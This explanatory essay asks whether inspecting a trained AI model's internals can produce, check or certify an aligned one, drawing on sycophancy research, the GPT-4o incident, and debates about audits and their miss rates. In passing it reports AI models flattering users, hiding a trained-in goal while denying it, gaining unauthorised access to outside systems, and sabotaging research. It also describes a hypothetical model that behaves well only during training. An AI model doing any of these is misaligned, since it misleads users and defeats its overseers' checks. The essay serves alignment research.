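# Can inspecting a trained AI model produce or certify an aligned one?

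## What does it mean to produce, check or certify an aligned model?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. An aligned model reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. Companies word this aim differently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes models that stay "helpful, honest, and harmless" on its research page *Alignment*. Knowing that you have built an aligned model is a separate problem from building one, and it is the problem that concerns the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) argues that as AI systems take on more consequential work, people need to know whether the systems are doing what people intend, and to be able to step in when they are not.

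Post-hoc interpretability is the study of a trained model's internals to find out what it computes. Researchers disagree about how much it can contribute to alignment. Sceptics point out that a description of a finished model contains no instructions for building a better one. Defenders reply that nobody can prove today's training methods correct, so somebody has to check the models they produce.

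### What a good score leaves open

The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are very large formulas with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers choose a scoring rule, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the score. At first the model scores well by predicting the next word of a text, and in later stages by giving good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such later stage, in which developers give the model a prompt, rate its responses on signals such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and adjust the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers design this process but not the mechanisms it produces. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that in almost all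 cases developers do not understand those mechanisms.

So a high score shows that a model does well on whatever the scoring rule measured, but not why. Sharkey and colleagues mention an image classifier that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, which works on photographs of catches. This kind of problem can be harder to spot in language models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though training had instilled it in only one. With the written reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, and a reader could not tell from the text which model was lying.

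Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, is a more everyday worry than hidden goals. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans. The model correctly answers humans, but when the user asks "are you sure?", it apologises and switches to the wrong answer. The researchers measured this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 factual questions. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, abandoned about 41% of its correct answers when challenged, which a test of only its first answers would have missed.

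### Tools for looking inside

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives an early definition of post-hoc interpretability as taking a trained model and trying to understand its predictions in terms that people can readily interpret. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) contrast this with "intrinsic" interpretability, where designers constrain the model's structure so that it serves as the explanation, as in a decision tree. Proponents of the intrinsic approach hold that only models designed to be explained can be explained, while proponents of the post-hoc approach hold that black-box models can be too, though it may be very hard.

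The name "post-hoc" is slightly misleading, because these methods can also be used during training. Developers can save copies of a model at any point in training, and a method that establishes some fact about the last copy can do the same for an earlier one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists catching misaligned behaviour during training as one current use of Anthropic's tools.

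Most of these tools work on activations, the internal numbers a network computes while processing an input. Input attribution instead scores each part of the input by how much it mattered to one output. A saliency map differentiates the output with respect to each pixel or word and marks the places where a small change would move the output a lot. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near a single case and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation, as *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2018) explains. SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players, and credits each input feature with its average effect across different combinations of the others. Madsen and colleagues describe how attribution could expose a biased hiring model by marking the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" as important to the recommendation. In the dinosaur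 exchange, an attribution might mark "are you sure?", which would be useful to know, but it would not show what the network did with those words or whether they matter in the next conversation. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, call LIME and SHAP explanations "intuitive but correlational".

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from activations. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes

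p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at some point in the network, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The result p is the estimated probability that the property holds. Suppose a network has only three activations, h = (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), and a sycophancy probe has w = (2, −1, 1) and b = −1. Then w · h = 1.6 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9, adding b gives 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71, so the probe puts the chance that this reply is sycophantic at 71%. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

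Researchers need labelled examples to find w and b. Genadi and colleagues collected activations from sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies and fitted a probe at each layer of Gemma-3. The layer 15 probe classified 99.6% of the validation examples correctly. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a cruder probe for deception that needs no fitting, because w is just the average activation on deceptive examples minus the average on honest ones. With either method, high accuracy means that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses that information to produce its answer. Sharkey and colleagues list this limitation among the open problems with probes.

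The other limit of a probe is that somebody has to think of the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without labels. Its motivation is that single neurons rarely stand for single things, and networks seem to represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. An SAE is a second, small network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

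h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + error

Each d is a dictionary direction, and each z measures how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps the error small while pushing most of the z values to zero, which is what "sparse" means here. *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula with an added constant.

An SAE with a dictionary of five directions might describe the earlier activation, (0.8, 0.1, 0.4), by giving a strength of 0.5 to the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8), 0.5 to (1, 0, 0), and zero to the other three. The weighted sum is (0.3, 0, 0.4) + (0.5, 0, 0) = (0.8, 0, 0.4), which leaves an error of (0, 0.1, 0). If the network uses that second number for something important, the explanation leaves it out. A researcher would look at many texts on which the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is active and perhaps label it "the user is expressing doubt". The label is a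 guess and can be wrong even if the error is zero.

Steering is the tool that changes the model instead of describing it. While the network is running, the researcher adds a multiple of some direction to the activations:

h_new = h + α · d

The direction d can come from a probe or from an SAE's dictionary, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. Moving the toy activation half a unit against the probe's direction lowers the probe's reading from 71% to 42%. The algebra guarantees that drop, but only an experiment can show whether the model's answers change. Genadi and colleagues steered a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The share of correct answers abandoned fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma-3 and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2, a small Meta model. Steering the MLP layers instead helped little and sometimes did harm, even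 though probes on those layers were up to 97.3% accurate in Gemma-3. Being able to read a property at some point in the network therefore doesn't mean you can control it from there. Simply instructing Llama to stay truthful raised its accuracy after a challenge from 37.2% to 48.2%, nearly as much as steering did (49.3%), though steering had a clearer lead in Gemma.

Sun and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B by adding directions from an SAE to its activations. They chose directions associated with addressing somebody rather than continuing a text. In the version trained for conversation, one of these directions raised the rate at which the model reversed its correct answers from 75% to 85%. A direction chosen for the opposite effect lowered the rate only to 74%. These results are decent evidence that the direction is related to sycophancy, but they give rather weak support to the idea that anyone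 could use it to cure sycophancy.

Circuit tracing, the most ambitious of these tools, follows the step-by-step computation behind a model's response to a single prompt. Anthropic introduced its version in March 2025. Researchers break the activations into interpretable pieces, as an SAE does, and then graph how the pieces at each layer influence those at the next, up to the output. They test the graph by altering a piece in the middle and checking whether the output changes as predicted. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes an Anthropic experiment that applies this kind of test with a related tool. When asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the model had the concept "France" active internally, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with "China", the answer changed to match. Such an intervention supports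 a causal claim, which attribution and probes on their own do not.

All these outputs take expertise to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a newer tool that turns an activation directly into English. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation closely match the original. The descriptions are much easier to use than a list of dictionary entries, but they sometimes contain invented details. When those details concern the model's internal reasoning, there is no original text to check them against.

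### Three jobs and three strengths of claim

Producing an aligned model means making it behave as intended. Checking a model means gathering evidence about whether it does, and certifying it means establishing, to a stated standard, that it does. People often confuse the three. Sycophancy is a good example for distinguishing them because a large company went through much of this sequence in public.

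On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it came to believe that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists remedies that include refining the training techniques and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. These are examples of producing, which means changing a model's weights or instructions to get one that behaves differently. Steering also counts as producing because it alters behaviour, although a steered Gemma-3 that still drops a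 third of its correct answers is hardly aligned.

Genadi and colleagues checked a model for sycophancy by challenging its answers and counting how often it reversed them. They could do this without knowing how to fix the sycophancy. Running a sycophancy probe on live conversations would also be a check, but it would use the model's activations instead of its outputs.

The easiest conclusion for a check to support is that the model has a fault. One transcript of the dinosaur exchange is enough to show that the model can abandon a correct answer under mild pressure, however many good transcripts there are. Evidence from the model's internals needs a bit more care because a probe can raise false alarms, but an investigator can follow up an alarm by looking for the behaviour itself.

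"We looked and found none" is a much weaker claim, and its value depends on the miss rate, the share of misaligned models that the check would wrongly pass. Before OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, its tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their reports against the good results and launched anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

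Inspecting the internals does not remove this problem. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tests whether probes trained on one kind of sycophancy detect another. The probes were trained on factual sycophancy, where a model first corrects a user's false claim and then accepts it, and tested on opinion sycophancy, where a model drops a neutral stance to endorse the user's view. They were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random sycophantic example above a random honest one (0.5 is no better than guessing). In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe scored 0.91 on factual sycophancy but 0.61 on opinion sycophancy. In Gemma-3-12B, the score fell only from 0.98 to 0.91. An auditor with only the factual probe could not tell which of these situations applied. To find out, the auditor would need labelled examples of opinion sycophancy,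 and so would already have to know to look for it. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, who is hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

Saying that a model has no flaw is a claim about every case, including untested ones. Certification usually requires less, and if the standard is narrow enough, counting failures in a test is sufficient. Suppose a repaired model gets 400 questions right and keeps all 400 answers when challenged. If its true reversal rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p is above roughly 0.75%. So an auditor could certify, with 95% confidence, that the model reverses fewer than 0.75% of its correct answers.

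That certificate covers only questions drawn from the same pool, with doubts worded the same way, so it does not extend to opinions or to a user who has been arguing for an hour. An aligned model has to behave well in situations its training did not cover, and nobody has a pool of such situations from which to draw 400 samples. To conclude "there is none" from the certificate, an auditor would need either a formal proof about the network or a good reason to think the same mechanism operates in untested cases.

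## Does knowing what a model does tell you how to build a better one?

Of the jobs post-hoc interpretability might do, it looks least suited to producing aligned models. Even after learning something valuable about a finished network, developers still have to decide what to do differently next time.

### Description is not construction

The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. A fact about how a model works is not a recipe for making a different model.
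2. To repair a fault, developers need a theory of how training produces such facts.
3. Inspecting a model does not, by itself, supply that theory.

If all three hold, inspection alone cannot produce an aligned model.

Let r be a training recipe, which consists of the network's design, the training data, the scoring rule and the random starting weights. Training turns r into a model, T(r), and inspection establishes some property of that model, f(T(r)), such as whether it abandons correct answers under pressure. To build a better model, developers have to find a new recipe r′ for which f(T(r′)) has the result they want, ideally before they pay for the training run. Inspection gives them this result only for recipes they have already used, and doesn't show how it would change if they changed the recipe.

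Even with a perfect sycophancy probe, a developer would not know whether to change the ratings, drop some conversations from the training data or add another stage of training. OpenAI explained its sycophantic GPT-4o update by how it had trained the model, and a map of the finished model's activations would not have contained that explanation.

Some simpler learning methods come with a theory of what training will produce. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview of the field, gives two examples. The perceptron, an early classifier, can always reach zero errors on its training examples if a straight line (or the equivalent in more dimensions) separates the two classes. A hard-margin support vector machine always finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. But for deep networks, the overview's author suspects that a large set of different models can reach about the same training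 error. If so, an honest network and a flattering one could both be in that set, and training error would not determine which one the developers get.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, applied the argument to a much worse fault: a moderately capable system that is planning to kill people. He argued that discovering the plan would not enable people to build a more capable system without one. They would have to work out how to train the plan away, then hope the same fix worked on a stronger system whose internals nobody had yet seen.

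It is close to a truism that a fact about a model does not by itself tell developers how to build a better one. It is also fairly clear that inspecting one model yields no theory of training, although inspecting a hundred might. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that developers need a theory to make repairs, which is too strong as worded.

### Repair by trial and error

Developers repair models without much theory all the time. They notice a fault, change something that seems relevant, train again and see whether the fault has gone. The crudest version is to throw the model away and start over. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this option in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), an account of his discussions with Chris Olah, who at the time led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah's word for it was a "mulligan", a golfer's free second shot. (Hubinger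 warns that the account is his own interpretation of what Olah believes.)

Inspection can separate aligned models from misaligned ones, but the chance of producing an aligned model depends on the training recipe. Suppose each training run has a probability q of yielding an aligned model, and the developers can recognise one perfectly. If the runs are independent, they will need 1/q runs on average, which is five if q is 20%. If q is zero, they will never succeed. But the runs may not be independent. If a fault comes from raters who enjoy flattery, retraining from new random weights will probably reproduce it.

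Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes all current practice as an expensive process of "guess-and-check", in which developers train a model, evaluate it, change the setup in ways they hope will work, and repeat. Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the alternative, compares training to an open-loop control system. A heater on a timer is an open-loop system because it runs whatever the temperature in the room. Goodfire wants a closed loop, like a thermostat, in which measurements guide training as it happens. Developers would then need less theory, but still some. You can install a thermostat without a theory of the weather, but you have to know that the heater warms the room. Similarly, developers need to know which change to the training makes a language model less sycophantic, and they learn that by changing the training.

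How far trial and error can go also depends on how severe the failures are. If AI systems improve gradually and the early failures are survivable, there is a decent case that ordinary engineering will be enough. Engineers rarely have a complete theory of what they build, and they reach high (though not perfect) reliability by noticing problems before they become catastrophic. On this view, a tool for noticing misalignment is very useful, but it is much less reassuring if a single failure could be fatal.

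Noticing misalignment does not solve it, and some researchers who welcome interpretability as a way to notice misalignment object when others promise that it will provide a solution. If the people who notice a problem can't fix it, somebody has to stop using the system. Yudkowsky doubts that this would help for long, because a less careful company could build the same thing a couple of years later. Inspection could also miss harms that don't come from a faulty model. For example, competition might push people to sacrifice everything except productivity, even if each person's AI system sincerely serves them.

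So the claim about repair is too broad. Developers need a theory of training only when failures are hidden or irreversible, which are the cases that most worry people like Yudkowsky.

### From trial and error to deliberate design

Olah's reply is that inspection can help to supply the theory. Hubinger lists "deliberate design" among four uses that Olah saw for interpretability. Machine learning researchers mostly make progress by trying many techniques and keeping whatever raises benchmark scores. Olah argued that with much better tools they could find out why a model works, improve it on purpose, and get a better idea of how it might fail. He compared the current approach to building bridges by piling up wood. People who have never seen another method may not realise the risks of a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when one is missing.

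Olah hoped for a field in which a large share of researchers would catalogue the mechanisms inside networks instead of building new networks. His team had already found some mechanisms that recur. For example, image classifiers often have one detector for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right, and combine the two into a general dog detector. Finding this in many networks, rather than just one, is evidence about what training tends to produce, which is the kind of knowledge that sceptics say is missing.

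Findings about how models work have led to better networks. Christopher Potts of Stanford gives several examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, including induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it, so after one mention of "Mrs Dalloway", the next "Mrs" makes "Dalloway" more likely. State space models, an alternative to the usual design, compress everything they have read into a fixed-size summary, which makes this kind of lookup difficult. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better versions, such as H3 and BASED. In another example, researchers found that image models were storing general information in patches of empty background. They added a few blank "register" tokens to hold it, and the models improved.

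In both cases, designers learned what was missing from a fact about existing networks, so studying a finished model can tell you something about how to build one. But someone still had to invent a new component and train a network with it to see whether it helped. This was fairly easy to check because benchmarks measure recall and image recognition well enough. There is no comparable benchmark for whether a model will stay honest in situations nobody has thought to test, so it is harder to confirm that a redesign has made a model more aligned.

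The 2023 post *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* is more pessimistic, and complains that researchers mostly use interpretability to analyse results after the fact. In the comments, one side still calls interpretability the "clear best bet" for reaching a principled understanding of deep learning, while the other suggests pursuing that understanding directly. Potts's examples slightly support the first view, but a handful of successful redesigns is far from a theory that predicts which training recipe will produce an honest model.

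Olah also considered the question open. He mainly wanted to know whether design based on understanding could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, where a program tries many network designs and keeps the best. If it could, AI would become more capable faster, which he considered a drawback, but he expected the benefit to alignment to outweigh it. If it couldn't, interpretability would have one less benefit but would still be useful for auditing. Sengupta and colleagues revived the idea of design based on understanding in 2025, arguing that interpretability should be a design principle for alignment and not an "auxiliary diagnostic tool".

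Designing a better model deliberately would take much more than inspection. Researchers would have to compare models trained in different ways, form a hypothesis about why they differ, and train new models to test it. Olah's team was working on "model diffing", a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, which could also show how one model changes during training. Researchers would then be using inspection to measure the results of training experiments. Olah's third use goes further and makes these measurements part of training, by rewarding a model for how it reaches an answer as well as for the answer itself.

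### Rebuilding a model from its parts

A more radical reply is to do without a theory of training. If people understood a model completely, they could write a new one out of the parts they understood and leave out any they didn't want. Olah imagined full interpretability as the reverse of a compiler. A compiler turns code that people write into instructions for a machine, and this process would turn a network into code that people can read. He accepted that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, but thought it could be faithful to the network and still comprehensible. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls the optimism of 2023, when researchers used small AIs to label combinations of neurons in a 512-neuron model and found one that represented "God". It seemed then that, with a bigger AI interpreter, people might solve alignment by tracing circuits.

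A more modest version would be to understand nearly all of the model, say 99.9%, and run only that part, so that a deceptive mechanism hidden in the remaining 0.1% would never operate. But this could also remove something useful. In the earlier toy example, the sparse autoencoder left an activation of 0.1 unexplained. Running the network on only the explained part would delete that 0.1, whether it carried a deceptive plan or a rule of grammar. The explained part could also hide something harmful. The label "the user is expressing doubt" doesn't explain why the direction's strength is 0.5 and not 0.53, and the rest of the network might respond to the difference. Thousands of individually harmless pieces might also be harmful in combination.

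In *Cars and Elephants* (2022), the AI researcher David Krueger argued that if it is feasible to understand advanced AI well enough to make it safe, it may be better to build understandable systems from the start. In his analogy, it is easier to make a broken-down car safe to drive by replacing parts of its engine than to make a working elephant safe by tweaking the elephant. The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that nobody has a car, only something like the one in *The Flintstones*, which moves because the people inside are running. On his view, people study the elephant to learn the mechanics and chemistry they would need to build an engine. Krueger answered that this makes the task harder, because researchers would then have to use interpretability tools to learn those principles as well as to describe the elephant.

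Another commenter on the post pointed out that people had no idea how to write a program that could do many of the things GPT-3 did, which is a good reason to study the network. But the commenter admitted that researchers had yet to extract an algorithm from a large network that people could not have written more easily themselves. Neel Nanda expected that even if AI systems turned out to consist of understandable pieces, the connections between the pieces would be so subtle that training would still assemble them better than human engineers could. In a follow-up post, *Mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering*, Krueger argued that the main obstacle was our limited ability to comprehend an explanation of something so complex. He saw no reason why starting from a finished network would make this any easier than starting from scratch.

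Krueger's last point seems right about human readers, but it is less clear how much it matters if AI systems do the reading and rebuilding. They could work at a scale no human team could manage, though people would have to trust them.

Of all the replies, rebuilding comes closest to producing an aligned model by inspection alone, because the parts would come from the old model. But to choose the parts, someone would need to know from another source which mechanisms make a model pursue what people intend, and the old model may have none. Removing a plan to deceive from a model without such mechanisms would make it less dangerous but not aligned.

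Olah's fourth use avoids the problem because developers never build the new model. They would train a network only to predict data, study what it had learned, and let people act on that knowledge. He called this microscope AI. A microscope version of Google Translate, for example, would show you everything the system had learned about language in order to translate, instead of giving you a translation. People could get some of the benefits of an advanced AI this way without aligning an agent, a system that itself takes actions in the world. Hubinger reports that Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and was mostly counting on the other uses.

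Both microscopes and rebuilding require a nearly complete understanding of a network. In the discussion of Krueger's post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that other uses need much less. He said you don't have to know how a model chooses between "is" and "was" to get some signal about whether it is lying. Krueger replied that you probably do. If Greenblatt is right, a partial understanding could be enough to detect a bad model even if it doesn't help anyone build a better one.

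## What does a check add when the training method cannot be proved correct?

Developers who believe their training method works but can't prove it can inspect the trained model and release it only if they find nothing wrong. Inspection then only has to find problems, since training produces the model. The finished model is the right thing to study because its behavior after release depends on its weights and the situations it encounters, not on how it got those weights.

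### Understanding as a filter

Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, set out a version of this view in *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment* (2020). He wanted developers to understand the systems they had built, and hoped this understanding would act as a "filter" that kept dangerous ones out of use. Most approaches to alignment he knew of started from a blueprint for an aligned system and tried to fill it in, but Filan had no blueprint of his own and no favourite among other people's.

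Filan assumed that developers would train advanced systems on simulated situations, and he gave several reasons why real situations would differ. Some are too complicated to simulate, such as everything the head of Amazon might face. Others depend on the system itself, because people will learn from its predictions or try to exploit it. Some events can't happen in training. In 2020 nobody knew the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a codebreaking challenge, so no training exercise could include them. A system that behaved well only during training could wait to misbehave until it saw those factors, which it could verify by multiplying them.

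The judgement has to come before the system acts, because the failure Filan had in mind was human extinction. He doubted that developers could rely on scaling up slowly and fixing problems as they appear, because someone will always be the first to use a system of a given power in a given field. If problems increase suddenly as systems get more powerful, developers won't be able to predict them from experience with weaker systems.

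His filter checks only whether a system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. He set aside deliberate misuse by people and harms that come from several systems interacting. A model that flatters its users could easily pass, so even a perfect version of the filter would establish much less than alignment.

An inspector also has to know what to look for. One definition of an agent is a system that observers can't usefully predict from its mechanics but can predict by assuming that it pursues some objective. Filan objected that this definition depends on the observer and on watching the system run, so it can't help someone who must decide beforehand. He wanted structural definitions, which refer only to facts that people can easily establish about a system before they run it. He compared this to temperature, which physicists can define by how a system's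 energy changes with its entropy but can also measure with a thermometer, with the same result for almost all systems. The filter needs a similar way to measure goals and beliefs. Filan admitted that nobody had yet defined "optimisation" or "belief" in satisfactory computational terms, and that it might not be feasible to extract the necessary information from a typical network.

Filan added that the tools should run on algorithms people already trust, and should use machine learning systems only if someone has first made those systems transparent and verified them. This condition has since become more awkward, because sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders are themselves trained networks. Taken strictly, it would rule out some of the most ambitious tools that researchers now use.

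There is also the practical question of when a system starts to act. Rohin Shah, who published the AI safety research digest Alignment Newsletter, raised it in a comment on the essay. His example was OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 mostly in simulation, played several games against humans along the way, and eventually played against anyone on the internet. Shah asked which of these steps counted as deployment. Filan answered that he wanted the analysis done before the system could cause a catastrophe, but he left it to others to work out when that would be.

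Misaligned behaviour has turned out to be hard to find. In 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. It found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude could have had internet access. The fourth, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and a check just before public release would have come too late to prevent it. Anthropic introduced an earlier check for a later model, Mythos Preview. According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, this was a 24-hour alignment review before the model was allowed to work more broadly as an agent inside the company.

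### Could developers afford to understand the model?

Shah agreed that analysing networks was useful and wanted more people to do it, but he broadly disagreed with the account of how it would prevent a catastrophe. Filan wanted "mechanistic" transparency, meaning an understanding of how a system's parts produce its behaviour on any input. Shah thought this was far too much to ask.

Shah's first objection was the cost of understanding a trained network. Training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost about $50. Researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years trying to understand one such classifier, which at $250,000 a year comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah thought the ratio might fall by a factor of ten if he included the cost of collecting data, and that later efforts would benefit from the lessons of the first. But he expected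 the work of understanding a network to grow in proportion to its size at best, if the network divides neatly into modules, and thought it more likely to grow faster.

Filan replied that training costs also grow faster than size. He took two rules of thumb from a paper on language models: the model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.05 as the training cost C rises, and to N^−0.08 as the number of parameters N rises. If the two can be set equal, which Filan said was not at all obvious, then

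C^0.05 = N^0.08, so C = N^1.6

A model with ten times the parameters would then cost about 40 times as much to train. The cost of understanding the model could also rise 40-fold without taking a larger share of the budget. Shah found the estimate reasonable but doubted that the cost of understanding would stay within that limit.

His second objection was that abstractions leak. People understand a complicated machine by summarising its parts, and a summary can omit the detail that causes the trouble. Programmers produce bugs even in programs they write entirely themselves. Filan suggested retraining each module until it matched its description more closely. He hoped the remaining errors would be unrelated to each other, and so would make the system work less well rather than cause a disaster. Shah asked why developers wouldn't run the description in place of the module, and guessed that this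 would work badly because no leak-free description exists. Filan's suggestion seems weak because it depends on the errors being independent, and they won't be if the system has learned something harmful that is spread across many modules.

The third objection was that a system better than any human may use concepts that nobody has. People can recognise a dog detector because they already know what a dog is. Shah expected unfamiliar concepts to appear soonest in fields such as protein folding, where people have little natural intuition. Filan could not think of a way to avoid the extra work of understanding them, but he hoped that people would learn the new concepts and reuse them on other systems. He also thought that specialists would usually understand a system's input data and could work forwards from there one module at a time.

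Shah compared this to understanding a laptop, which he said he could not do mechanistically despite years of training in computer science. Filan answered that nobody needs to follow every logic gate. Laptop companies understand the main subsystems and how they fit together, and he would settle for that level of understanding. But those companies also designed the subsystems, whereas Shah thought a network trained all at once was more like a laptop that had fallen out of the sky. He also thought that developers who built a network module by module would find it hard to compete with those who didn't.

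Shah has been right so far about full understanding. In its February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic concedes that it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgement by studying a model in isolation. But a filter can be useful without full understanding. In reply to another commenter, Filan imagined tools that would return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", and said the question was how often they would return "don't know". Real tools will also sometimes return "OK" for a dangerous model, so their usefulness also depends on how reliable an "OK" is.

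### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers train 1,000 models with a method that gives an aligned model 80% of the time. They then apply a check that passes 95% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The check passes 760 of the 800 aligned models and 20 of the 200 misaligned ones, so about 97% of the models that pass (760 of 780) are aligned.

If the training method works only 20% of the time, the same check passes 190 of the 200 aligned models and 80 of the 800 misaligned ones. Only 190 of the 270 models that pass, about 70%, are aligned. A pass therefore gives much less assurance than before, even though the check is just as accurate.

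Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let p be the chance, before the check, that training produced an aligned model. Let a be the chance that an aligned model passes, and m the miss rate, which is the chance that a misaligned model passes. Then

P(aligned | pass) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)m)

The top line is the chance that a model is aligned and passes. The bottom line is the chance that it passes at all. The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance that a model is aligned divided by the chance that it isn't:

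odds after a pass = p / (1 − p) × a / m

With a = 0.95 and m = 0.1, a pass multiplies any prior odds that the model is aligned by 9.5. Odds of 4 to 1 become 38 to 1, and odds of 1 to 4 become about 2.4 to 1. The table shows the chance that a model is aligned after it passes, for a = 0.95.

| Chance of alignment before the check | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 1% | Miss rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.999% |
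| 80% | 97.4% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 20% | 70.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 49.0% | 90.6% |

Suppose a regulator demands 99.9% confidence that a model is aligned. If the training method produces an aligned model 80% of the time, the check can miss no more than about 0.4% of misaligned models. If the method works 20% of the time, the limit is about 0.024%, or one in 4,200. An inspector who understands the check completely still can't tell which limit applies without knowing how often the training method works. In this sense, inspection alone cannot certify a model, because the confidence that a pass justifies depends on the training method. That dependence disappears only if the check never misses a misaligned model, in which case it amounts to a proof.

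A good check still removes most of the risk that the training method leaves. A pass cuts the chance of misalignment from 20% to 2.6% when p is 80%, and from 1% to about 0.1% when p is 99%.

The formula also clarifies an argument that Evan Hubinger made and Shah quoted against Filan. Hubinger wrote that once someone can hand you any model and ask whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost", and that developers should instead design training to avoid deceptive models. In the formula, an arbitrary model is one with a low p. Doubling the odds that training gives an aligned model has exactly the same effect as halving the miss rate, so it makes sense for developers to work on whichever is easier. Hubinger thinks training is easier to improve. Filan could accept this, since he imagined that somebody would find a theory of how to build aligned AI, roughly follow it, and then use transparency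 to check the result.

The calculation assumes that nobody trained the model to pass the check. Such training can raise the miss rate without making more models aligned, which matters a great deal when developers retrain a model that failed the check.

### What a fail is worth

Filan assumed that developers would check for disaster if doing so were easy, and would not deploy a system that failed. How much they should trust a failed check also depends on p. With the same check and a training method that works 99% of the time, about 50 of 990 aligned models fail, along with 9 of the 10 misaligned ones, so only 15% of the models that fail are misaligned. A 15% chance of misalignment could still justify a long investigation, but developers who find that most alarms are false may start to ignore them.

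*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) gives a more extreme example. In its experiment, people read records of AI research and judged whether somebody had sabotaged it. They flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 benign ones. About half the cases contained sabotage, and the researchers had told the auditors to assume a 50% chance of sabotage at the start. If the auditors flagged cases at the same rates when only 1% were sabotaged, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. The researchers present this as an illustration, not a forecast, because auditors might behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare. They also note that real auditors could not expect to start with such an accurate estimate of how common sabotage is.

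A correct alarm also has to reach someone who will act on it. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an audit's value as the probability that it catches a fault, times the probability that the evidence is good enough, times the probability that somebody reports it. The paper assumes a 60% chance of reporting for the least independent auditors that it credits at all. Suppose a check catches 90% of misaligned models, the evidence is always good enough, and the auditors report 60% of what they catch. Then only 54% of misaligned models get stopped, and the miss rate rises from 10% to 46%. With p at 80%, a model that passes has an 89% chance of being aligned, instead of 97%.

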